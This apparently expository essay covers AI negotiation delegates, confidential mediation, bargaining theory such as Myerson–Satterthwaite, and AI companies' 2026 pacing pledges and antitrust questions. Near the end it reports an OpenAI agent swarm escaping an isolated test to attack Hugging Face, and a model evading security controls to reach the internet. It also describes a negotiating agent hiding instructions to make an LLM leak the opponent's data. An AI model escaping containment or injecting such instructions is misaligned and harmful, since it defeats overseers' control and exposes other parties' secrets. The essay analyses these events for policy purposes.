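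These results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial models. The nine models tested belong to the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 families, which were already old by November 2026. They ran in compressed form on one workstation whose graphics card could not hold the largest of them. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got a match only 2.5 percent of the time, because it nearly always exceeded the 90-second limit for a reply. Each model received one untuned prompt, while the imitator had learned from the optimizer's games against some of the same programs it faced in the test. Poor arithmetic in an old model also does not reliably predict how its successors will perform, as the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 in PieArena shows.

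The agents in the tournament also exchanged only prices, so the LLMs had little use for language. For that narrow task, a small specialized program may be a better delegate than even a strong LLM. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, several frontier LLMs and programs that calculate with explicit probabilities. The programs gained the most, although other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. A company could combine the two approaches, as CICERO did, by using a specialized program to choose the offer and an LLM to explain it.

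De Avila-Armenta and colleagues work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated freight negotiation. They disclose this and have published their code and data. The prices are synthetic, and no real shipper or carrier took part.

### Automated supplier negotiation

Companies already use AI agents to negotiate routine contracts. Vaccaro and colleagues write that Walmart adopted software from Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. They also note that AI agents have begun to negotiate legal contracts with each other. In a 2023 demonstration, software from the British company Luminance negotiated a confidentiality agreement for both sides, and people only had to sign it.

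These examples show that companies are willing to use such software, but not that it gets better terms than a human buyer would. To test that, a company would have to randomly assign similar suppliers to software or human buyers, then track deliveries and disputes as well as prices. Vendors' savings figures cannot replace that comparison, because a company may give the software its easiest contracts.

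When no buyer has time to reopen a contract, the organization usually renews it on the old terms. An AI agent could therefore be worth using for these contracts even if it negotiated somewhat worse than a good buyer. A better deal for the organization is not necessarily a joint gain, though, because it may come at the supplier's expense.

### When a delegate's word binds its principal

A human representative can bind a company when acting within the authority the company gave. In many legal systems, a representative who exceeds that authority can still bind the company if the company's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe the authority existed. A secret spending limit may therefore not protect the company.

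The law generally treats a program's actions as those of the company using it. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot hold authority as an employee does. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer about refunds, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case concerned misleading information rather than a negotiated contract, but a company that blamed its AI agent for a bad concession would probably lose too.

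A price agreed by software may be binding even if it is absurd. In 2017, after a technical fault, trading programs on the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine completed several trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and in 2020 Singapore's highest court ruled that doing so broke its contract. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court asked what the programmer knew when writing the software. That test is harder to apply to an LLM, because nobody writes its offers in advance.

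A company can reduce the risk by telling the other side in advance what its AI agent may agree to. For example, it might tell a supplier that the agent can renew contracts worth up to $50,000, but that anything larger takes effect only when a named manager confirms it. The limit protects the company, and the supplier knows when it has a deal.

States have stricter rules about who can commit them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit the state by virtue of their office. Other representatives normally need a document called full powers, which names the person who may act for the state. If someone without authority agrees to a treaty, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

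A government could try to change these rules, but it has little reason to. Walmart has thousands of small contracts and can absorb a few bad ones. A state signs far fewer treaties, and a single mistake in an arms agreement could leave it vulnerable for years. Signing takes a minute, so automating it would save almost no time. The other side also wants a leader's signature because a leader, unlike software, will face political consequences for breaking the agreement.

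AI delegates could still exchange offers and draft a text for governments to consider. Diplomats can already sign a text *ad referendum*, which counts as a full signature only if their state confirms it. A text from an AI delegate would need at least as much review, and the government could still refuse it. The US and Soviet governments both refused the compromise that Nitze and Kvitsinsky reached on their walk in the woods.

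## Confidential mediation and honest disclosure

Even if a party trusts its own delegate with its reservation value, it has no safe way to use that number in the talks. Confidential mediation is a proposed solution in which each party tells a neutral system its true limits, and the system reveals only whether a deal is possible and on what terms.

### The proposal

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes negotiations in which each principal has an AI delegate and the delegates talk to a neutral AI mediator. The mediator hears private information from both sides, looks for a deal both would think well of, and proposes it. In ordinary disputes, a third party both sides trust could run the mediator. For higher stakes, Forethought suggests a cryptographically secure system whose code everyone can read. Forethought says nobody can provide that level of security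 today, and recommends starting with questions as small as the temperature of a shared office.

A more specific design puts an LLM inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware designed to run a known program in isolation and to prove to outsiders which program is running. The person who proposed it calls it a conceptual sketch and has not tested it. It has five steps:

1. The parties read and approve the program, including the LLM's instructions.
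2. The hardware produces a signed statement, or attestation, that it is running that program.
3. Each party encrypts its true position so that only this hardware can read it.
4. The LLM compares the positions and announces either a possible deal with its minimum conditions, or no deal.
5. If there is no deal, the system deletes everything it received.

If the parties were arguing only about price, a program that compares two numbers would be enough. The LLM handles conditions that are hard to write as numbers. For instance, a government might accept inspections at every site except two, provided the other side publishes its stockpile first. An LLM could detect that the other side's definition of "site" would cancel the exception, and suggest wording that both could accept.

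Parties have good reason to fear that an opponent will exploit a limit it learns, and that failed talks will leave each side knowing the other's weak points. The design addresses both fears, but it works only if the parties tell the system the truth, and encryption does not give them an incentive to be truthful.

### Why a party would still shade its report

Suppose an object is worth c to its seller and v to a buyer. Each number is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each side knows only its own. Both send a sealed price to a confidential system. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise the system announces that there is no deal and deletes both prices.

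Take a buyer with a value of 0.6 who expects the seller to be honest. If the buyer bids b, the seller's price will be below b with probability b, and the buyer will then pay 0.75b on average. The buyer's expected gain is therefore

b × (v − 0.75b).

An honest bid of 0.6 gives the buyer an average gain of 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.45) = 0.09, while a bid of 0.4 gives 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.12. The lower bid loses some deals but saves enough on the others to raise the average gain by a third. The buyer gains by lying because its report helps set the price, even though the system keeps every report secret.

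The seller has the same incentive to ask for more than its cost. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) use an equilibrium of this game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had found, in which neither side can do better by changing its bidding rule. The buyer bids ⅔v + 1/12 and the seller asks ⅔c + ¼. The bids meet only if

v − c ≥ ¼.

If the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's cost is 0.4, the buyer bids about 0.62, the seller asks for about 0.52, and they trade. If the buyer's value is 0.6 and the seller's cost is the same, the buyer bids 0.48, which is below the seller's ask, and they miss a deal worth 0.2.

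If every worthwhile trade happened, the average gain would be 1/6. According to Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, the parties in this equilibrium get 9/64, or 84 percent of that. They trade 28 percent of the time, although a worthwhile trade exists 50 percent of the time. They therefore miss almost half of the possible deals, but only the least valuable ones.

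### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A cleverer procedure might seem able to recover the missing 16 percent. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that none can. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller of a single indivisible object. Each knows its own valuation, the two valuations are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a known range. The ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a worthwhile deal exists or that none does. Both parties care only about their average gain in money. Under these conditions, no procedure can have all four of the following properties:

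- It is incentive-compatible, which here means that honesty is each party's best choice if the other is honest.
- Each party, knowing its own valuation, expects to do at least as well as by staying away.
- No outsider adds money.
- The parties trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

The revelation principle extends the proof to every possible procedure, including an LLM that shuttles between the parties for months. For any procedure, one could build a system that takes each party's true valuation, works out how that party would have bluffed, and submits the bluff on its behalf. The outcome would be the same, and no party would gain by misreporting its valuation because the system already bluffs for it. It is therefore enough to check the systems in which no party gains by lying, and none of those has the other three properties.

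In the honest version of the uniform example, the mediator asks for true valuations, announces a deal only if the value v exceeds the cost c by at least ¼, and sets the price at (v + c + ½)/3. No procedure achieves a higher average total gain. But if the value is 0.6 and the cost is 0.4, the mediator has to announce that there is no deal even though it knows one exists. If it proposed the deal anyway, future parties would expect that and start shading their valuations again.

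Software may have an advantage here because an attested program can follow its rule every time, while a human mediator who could see the missed deal would find it hard to stay silent. This advantage is limited because the parties can leave the system and keep bargaining on their own. If they expect to do that, they will adjust their reports to account for it.

Who owns the mediator also matters. Myerson and Satterthwaite work out what a broker would do if it maximized its own profit and the parties could trade only through it. The table compares this broker with the other two cases. The last two figures for the broker follow from its trading rule.

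| | Smallest difference that leads to a trade | How often the parties trade | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Best procedure without subsidy | ¼ | 28% | 84% |
| Broker maximizing its profit | ½ | 12.5% | 50% |

In the last row, the broker keeps half of the gain, so the parties get a quarter of what was possible. A company that sold confidential mediation for a cut of each deal would have some of the broker's incentives.

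All these results assume that people work out the equilibrium, but in experiments they usually don't when a game is new to them. Crawford replaces this assumption with a simpler model of how people think. Traders who assume the other side's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 bid too aggressively and trade only 12.5 percent of the time. Those who expect to face such an opponent bid more cautiously and trade 35 percent of the time. Both types would report honestly to the system that bluffs for them and would trade 28 percent of the time, which is much better for the first type and slightly worse for the second. Neither would have to work out the equilibrium, which few ministries could do.

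### What makes honest reports more likely

The theorem rules out a guarantee under stated conditions, so one way forward is to change them. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a simple example. If the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade, and neither side can gain by lying.

Outside evidence can have a similar effect. Suppose audited accounts show that the seller's cost is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the buyer's published sales show that the object is worth between 0.5 and 0.8 to it. A price of 0.5 is then acceptable to both wherever their true values fall in those ranges, and neither has to report anything. Evidence that narrows the ranges but leaves them overlapping still limits how far a party can plausibly misstate its cost or value. A confidential system could accept documents that a party would never show its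 opponent, as long as an auditor or another trusted source had signed them. Such documents help verify costs and stockpiles, but they help much less with a government's resolve, since no document proves how long a leader is willing to hold out.

When parties deal with each other repeatedly, a mediator can compare each party's claims with its record. If a supplier's costs are usually high in three months of the year, the mediator can let it claim high costs only three times a year. The supplier then does best by saving its claims for the months when they are true. The mediator can also ration claims across issues, by letting each party call only five of twenty issues vital. Both methods require many similar decisions and a good idea of how often each claim should be true, which a company renewing contracts may have but two states negotiating one arms treaty do not.

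Bundling issues also gives the parties more to trade, as in the earlier exchange of X for Y, but it gives them more to misreport too. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies the smallest extension of the original problem, with two parties and two assets. Even in this case, each party has three private numbers instead of one.

A sponsor can pay to make honest reporting worthwhile for both sides. The buyer pays the seller's reported cost, the seller receives the buyer's reported value, and the sponsor covers the difference. With a value of 0.6 and a cost of 0.4, the buyer pays 0.4, the seller gets 0.6, and the sponsor pays 0.2. Neither side's report affects its own price, so neither has a reason to misreport. But the sponsor pays 1/6 on average, as much as the whole gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy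 would achieve the same result. The parties could also collude against the sponsor by reporting a value of 1 and a cost of 0 and splitting the money. A government that badly wants peace between two others might still be willing to pay the subsidy.

The theorem also assumes that one side owns the whole object at the start. In 1987 Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed that partners with roughly equal shares can divide a business efficiently, because a partner who doesn't yet know whether it will buy or sell has less reason to distort the price. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2014), Garratt and Pycia drop the assumption that money is worth the same to a party regardless of what else it has, and find that efficient trade is possible if preferences don't depend too strongly on private information.

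Parties may also start out unsure of their own limits. In Gottardi and Mezzetti's *Shuttle Diplomacy* (2024), the mediator moves between the parties, gradually helping each discover what a settlement is worth to it and proposing terms along the way. In their model, this always allows an efficient settlement, whereas a mediator who acts only once cannot guarantee one. This result favours a system that interviews the parties over several rounds, though such a system offers less to a party that already knows its limit and wants to hide it.

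### When a mediator changes the outcome

The seller in these examples can always keep the object. When the alternative to a deal is war, a mediator also faces the problem of whether the parties will believe anything it tells them.

In the earlier example from Fearon's model, B hides high war costs so that A will demand 0.7 of the prize instead of 0.9. If a mediator passes on what B says, B has the same reason to lie to the mediator. If the mediator promises to tell A nothing, B can safely be honest, but A learns nothing and the risk of war stays the same.

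Fey and Ramsay (2010) proved in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* that, in a broad class of disputes, any result the parties can reach through a mediator, they can reach by talking directly. This holds whatever the mediator wants, however often it visits each side, and whether or not the meetings are private. The proof assumes that the uncertainty is about each side's own costs or resolve, that either side can always refuse a settlement and fight, and that the mediator has no information except what the parties tell it. It also assumes that the mediator can't add money, make threats or change the options on the table. An AI system that finds a trade nobody had thought of changes the options, so the result doesn't count against searching for better packages.

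A mediator with its own information can do more. In 1990 the American official Robert Gates visited India and Pakistan during a crisis and shared findings from US intelligence and war games suggesting that neither would gain from a war. Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed data on 688 disputes between states and found that mediators who only passed messages had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. This result fits their theory, but mediators may be called to the hardest disputes, which would make them look less effective than they are. *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (2020) argues that diplomats who know the country and the combatants well are harder to mislead. An AI mediator that can analyse satellite images or trade records may therefore be more useful than one that only keeps secrets well.

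The parties to a dispute may not believe even a well-informed mediator. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, considers a mediator that only wants to prevent war. It would tell side A that side B is determined to fight whether or not that was true, because the warning makes A demand less. A knows this and ignores the warning. A mediator that shares some of A's interests would not advise A to give something up without good reason, so A can believe its warning. A later article, *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, uses its own model and data and finds the opposite, that impartial mediators generally do better. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, adds that a mediator that wants to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited amount of bias or indifference.

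An LLM trained to maximize the number of agreements is very close to a mediator that nobody should believe. Its developers could instead write a rule that the mediator never misstates what it knows, and the parties could use attestation to check that the approved program is running. That may be enough for a short program, but it is weaker evidence of honesty for an LLM, because people can't tell what an LLM will say by reading its instructions and verifying its model file.

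### Concealing strength from a strong opponent

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) presents a model in which a mediator with no money, power or information of its own does reduce the risk of war. Mediation helps in this model because the parties are unsure about each other's military strength. Unlike an opponent's suffering in a war, an opponent's strength affects a party's own payoff from fighting.

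As an example of how the mediator helps, consider two states that dispute a prize worth 1, when a war would destroy 30 percent of it. Each state is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong state always beats a weak one and takes the remaining 0.7, while evenly matched states get 0.35 each on average. A strong state that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects 0.525 from a war, so it would reject an equal split.

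Both states tell the mediator in private whether they are strong. The mediator then follows this rule:

| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 for the strong side with probability ⅝, and 50–50 with probability ⅜ |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, and otherwise quits, which leads to war |

A strong state that gets a 50–50 proposal can't tell whether its opponent is weak. Under the rule, the chance that the opponent is weak is 3 in 7, so the expected value of war is (3 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.35)/7 = 0.5. The state gains nothing by fighting and can accept. A weak state expects 0.4375 whether it tells the truth or claims to be strong, so it has no reason to lie. War breaks out only when both states are strong and the mediator quits, which happens 12.5 percent of the time.

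If the mediator revealed each side's strength to the other, a strong state would insist on a 70–30 split with every weak one. Weak states would then gain more by claiming to be strong. To keep them honest, the mediator would have to quit in 80 percent of the cases where both sides claimed to be strong, and the risk of war would rise to 20 percent. Withholding this information therefore makes war less likely. In the general model, Hörner and colleagues find that the mediator prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who could enforce a decision. They also find that simple direct talks prevent fewer wars for some levels of war damage and uncertainty about the other side's strength.

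The rule depends on a mediator who will walk away and let a war start. Hörner and colleagues accept that if a mediator can't commit to this, mediation may be no better than direct talks. Attested software could make the commitment more believable, but the governments paying for it could still send a diplomat the next day. A foreign ministry also seems unlikely to approve a program designed to abandon some talks at random.

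The rule is also fragile in practice. In a laboratory test of this kind of mediation, people reported more honestly to the mediator than to each other, but they did not avoid conflict more often, even when a computer followed the optimal rule. The numbers above may explain why. A strong state that receives a 50–50 proposal is exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting, so it will prefer to fight if it suspects that even a few weak states have lied.

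### Three ways to keep the secrets

Parties that want a confidential mediator can choose between cryptography, special hardware and people.

Secure multi-party computation lets several computers calculate a result without revealing the inputs to any of them. A buyer with a limit of 62 could split it into three random-looking numbers that add up to 62, such as 1,904, −731 and −1,111, and send one to each of three servers run by different organizations. No server can work out the limit from its own number, but together the servers can compute with such pieces and reconstruct only the final answer. In 2008 about 1,200 Danish farmers used this method to trade sugar-beet production contracts without showing their bids to the only company that bought their beets.

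Trusted hardware keeps the data inside a protected part of one machine and can run an LLM at close to normal speed. A human institution, such as a law firm, a UN office or a respected religious community, relies on its staff to keep the data confidential.

| | What it protects | Main cost | What the parties have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | The inputs, even from the people who run the servers | Far too slow for long work with an LLM; someone must write the rule as a calculation in advance | Enough of the servers don't collude, and the software has no serious flaws |
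| Trusted hardware | The inputs while the program runs, and proof of which program it is | Special machines, expert review and physical guards | The manufacturer is honest, the chip is sound and nobody tampers with it |
| Human institution | Whatever its staff keep to themselves | Fees and time | The staff are honest and can resist hackers, bribes and court orders |

The assumption about tampering is a strong one, because researchers have broken successive generations of trusted hardware since 2018. The early attacks mostly used software that inferred secrets from how the processor behaved, and manufacturers patched many of those flaws. In 2025 several academic teams attacked current Intel and AMD systems by placing a device between the processor and its memory. Some of the equipment cost less than $1,000. In some cases the researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations, which would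 let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. A party's opponent could use this method to read the reservation value that the party sends to the machine.

Intel and AMD say their products aren't meant to withstand this kind of attack. That may be reasonable for a bank renting space in a guarded data centre, but an intelligence service might well get access to the building. For talks between states, neither side should host the machine. Both could inspect it, guard it together and destroy it afterwards. They could also divide the work between machines from different manufacturers in different countries, so that an attacker would have to break several at once. The same precautions would matter if states later used such hardware to check compliance with an agreement.

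An LLM can leak secrets even on perfectly secure hardware. A party might hide instructions in its submission, as one agent in the MIT competition did in its messages, and get the LLM to repeat what the other side wrote. A safer design has the LLM process the two submissions separately, turning each into a fixed form that its author checks, and then uses a short ordinary program to compare the forms. The parties lose some of the creative compromises that were the reason for using an LLM, but they could recover some of these by having the LLM draft options from public material before anyone submits a secret.

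### What a yes or no gives away

Suppose a buyer will pay at most 62, on a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the system announces a deal whenever the seller's reported minimum is no higher than the buyer's limit. The seller can find that limit by reporting different minimums. It reports 51 and hears that a deal exists, so the limit is at least 51. It then tries 76 and 63, and hears "no deal" both times. It tries 57, 60, 61 and 62, and hears "deal" each time. After these seven answers, the seller knows that the limit is 62.

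Each answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so seven answers are enough for up to 2⁷ = 128 of them. On a continuous scale of 100 points, seven answers locate a fixed limit to within one point. The system therefore has to cap the number of attempts. The seller in this example would still have 25 possibilities left after two answers and 12 after three.

A company could get around a cap on attempts by trying again through a subsidiary or claiming that its position had changed. To make this harder, the system could require both parties to agree to every new attempt and keep their original reports sealed until a fixed date. The untested design proposes deleting everything after a failure, which makes the cap harder to enforce because, without earlier records, the system can't distinguish a new position from a probe. It would have to keep at least a record of who had tried and when.

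More detailed answers reveal confidential positions faster. One idea raised in the same design is to tell parties how close they came without revealing their positions. With two parties that is impossible, because a seller that reported a minimum of 70 and hears that the gap was 8 knows that the buyer reported a maximum of 62. The terms of a successful deal can reveal just as much. If the price is the midpoint, a buyer that reported 70 and pays 60 knows that the seller reported 50, and will still know it when the contract comes up for renewal. Rounding prices to the nearest ten would hide some of this. With three or more parties, reporting only "no deal" also conceals who refused.

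Binding the parties to the result makes probing risky, because a seller that reports 51 to test the buyer would have to sell as soon as the system found a match. Two companies can agree to this in advance by contract. Governments will usually insist on reviewing any text before it commits them, so an opponent can probe them with little risk, and they need the strictest cap.

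## Agreements among AI companies

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said their industry was moving too fast, but their companies kept competing to build more capable models. Forethought suggests that automated negotiation could help AI companies find alternatives to racing and commit to them. That depends on why they race. Better information might end the race if each company would stop once it believed the others would, but a mediator could do little if each would keep going whatever the others did, even if they all regretted it.

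### Two versions of the race

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause work on their next model or race to finish it. The table shows two possible sets of payoffs. Game theorists call one a prisoner's dilemma and the other a stag hunt.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 2 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |

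In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although a joint pause would give them 3 each. Talk alone doesn't change this, because the companies could easily agree to pause and each would still have a reason to break the agreement. This is a commitment problem like the ones Fearon described.

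A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make pausing the better choice in every case, and repeated interaction can sometimes create such a penalty without a court. Suppose the companies choose again every year, and each will race forever once it sees the other race. A company that races then gains 1 this year and loses 2 in every later year, so pausing is worthwhile if next year's payoff counts for at least a third as much as this year's. This works only if each company can tell when the other is racing, and it fails if one year of racing is enough to win for good.

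New evidence of danger can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If both companies came to value racing alone at 2.5 instead of 4, because the racer might lose control of its own model, neither would want to race against a rival that paused.

In a stag hunt, each company wants to do whatever the other does. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Pausing is therefore at least as good when

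4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3.

A company that puts the chance at 50 percent expects a payoff of 2 from pausing and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If good evidence raises its estimate to 80 percent, it expects 3.2 from pausing and 2.8 from racing, so it pauses. Credible information can therefore end this kind of race without penalties.

A promise alone may not be credible, though. A company that intends to race still gains if its rival pauses, because it gets 3 instead of 2, so it has a reason to promise a pause whether or not it plans to keep its word. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990. When the economist Gary Charness tested it in a laboratory ten years later, such promises helped people cooperate, provided they made them before choosing what to do. AI companies have far more at stake than his subjects did, and would probably want evidence from an outsider.

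Real companies also differ in how far ahead they are. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarizes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that includes this gap in a model of two racers. One of the model's four outcomes, "Trust", resembles the stag hunt. In another, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. According to the article, the way out of Subversion in the model is for the laggard to see a catastrophe as worse, and restricting its supply of chips does not achieve that.

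OpenAI describes its position as something like a stag hunt. It wrote in November that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. That may well be true, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to write the same thing, since it too gains when its rivals slow down.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

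A company that fears pausing alone can promise to pause only if enough others do. Suppose each of five companies names the smallest number of companies, including itself, that would have to pause for it to take part. A names 2, B and C name 3, D names 5 and E names 6.

| Size of the group | Companies willing to join at that size |
|---|---|
| 2 | A |
| 3 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 5 | A, B, C, D |

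A, B and C join because all three accept a group of three and no larger group is possible. The five companies cannot meet E's condition on their own, perhaps because E wants a sixth developer, such as a Chinese one, to pause as well. If E lowered its condition to five, D's condition would also be met, and all five could join.

If the companies wait for one another, even A, B and C may never start, because each needs at least one other to go first. Pledges that take effect at the same moment solve this problem, and a public register could coordinate them.

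Each company could instead send its number to a confidential mediator, who announces only the largest group whose conditions are all met. Secrecy matters because a company that knew A, B and C would pause even if it didn't could stay out and keep racing. The mediator could also tell E that lowering its number to 5 would bring everyone in. That message would reveal a lot about the other companies' numbers, so the companies should decide beforehand whether to allow it.

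No mediator can make E report honestly. If E would accept a group of five but would rather race while others pause, it can still report that it needs six. A, B and C could protect themselves by refusing to pause unless all five companies do. E would then gain nothing by refusing, because everyone would keep racing. But if E does need a sixth member, this demand prevents a pause that A, B and C could have had on their own.

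The pledges also have to be enforceable. In the prisoner's dilemma, an enforceable promise to pause if the other company does would leave each company choosing between a payoff of 3 if both pause and 1 if both race, so both would sign. Without enforcement, both companies go back to racing.

### What each company would have to disclose

A number is not enough, because the companies also have to agree on what a pause is. The untested design for an LLM on secure hardware, described earlier, includes a scenario in which each AI laboratory encrypts and submits:

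- how many months it is from being able to train a model of a given size
- which safety measures it would adopt, and how many other laboratories would have to adopt them too
- how it wants to check that the others comply
- what it could never accept, such as giving a particular rival more than a certain head start

The LLM looks for a set of measures that satisfies every submission, including conditions that a simple count of members would miss. For example, one company might accept a pause on training runs above 10²⁶ calculations only if it can keep doing safety research, so the LLM would need a definition of safety research that the other companies also accept.

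The time until a company's next model is probably the most sensitive item, and is easy to misstate. A company that is a year away could claim to be one month away, then ask for something in return for a six-month delay that would barely affect it. An outside evaluator with access to the company's computers could sign a statement of its real progress, much as an auditor signs a supplier's accounts. The mediator would then rely less on each company's word, but the evaluator would hold information that every competitor wants.

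### What the companies did in 2026

Companies made most of their 2026 commitments individually. In February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This revised pledge was also conditional, but rivals could not meet its condition by joining a pause.

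In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents left an isolated test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared the same month. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

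Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI matched the pledge. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of Amodei's plan within hours.

Embedded evaluators can supply the evidence that companies in a stag hunt need, because they can see whether a company has quietly resumed training. Since mid-October, six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given all the access it promised,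 partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. Payment could also weaken the evidence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a good reason to avoid upsetting its client.

On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. They agreed that companies should monitor their models, give an internal team the power to verify safety, use an external auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the 308-word accord sets no deadlines or penalties, and that every signatory already had similar controls. The accord covers more companies than Anthropic's September pledge, but none of its four measures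 limits how fast they can develop AI.

Both leading companies also slowed some of their own work. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model gains its basic abilities, from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. The delay was only partial. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research continued and would make up some of the lost time.

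These delays don't fit either game very well, because in both games a company that expects its rivals to race should race too. Perhaps a short delay sets a company back much less than it does in the games. Safety can also bring a company commercial benefits. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the same practices. Such benefits may be enough to justify a six-week delay, but probably not a two-year one. In early November, ABC News reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

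In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it to improve the abilities of future models. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). He proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every leading company, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic was therefore willing to support a wait for everyone at least four times as long as the one it adopted alone. This suggests that competition does hold Anthropic back and that it might do more if others joined it, although supporting a law that may never pass commits it to little.

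No company has reported using an AI mediator or delegate in taking any of these steps. A mediator would have had little to do, because the companies mostly made public statements and waited to see whether others would match them.

### What competition law allows

By 21 September, AI users in Florida and California had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the users allege that the companies restrained competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. To win, the users would have to show that the companies had an agreement, and endorsing a rival's essay may not count as one.

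The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal per se, without considering whether they had good effects. Courts judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", which weighs its benefits to competition against its harms. An agreement to release fewer or later models could count as a restriction on output. If its only purpose was to slow development, Holland & Knight think a safety motive is unlikely to make it legal.

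The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. One respondent in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts, cited the case as a reason to doubt that agencies can accept a loss of competition in return for more safety.

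The table shows how US law would probably treat several ways of cooperating or slowing down.

| What the companies do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Companies share technical details of attacks and defences | Usually lawful |
| Companies do joint safety research but set their own timetables | Usually judged under the rule of reason |
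| Companies jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all | Generally protected, even if it would reduce competition |
| Companies agree on release dates or a ceiling on capabilities | High risk, and possibly illegal per se |

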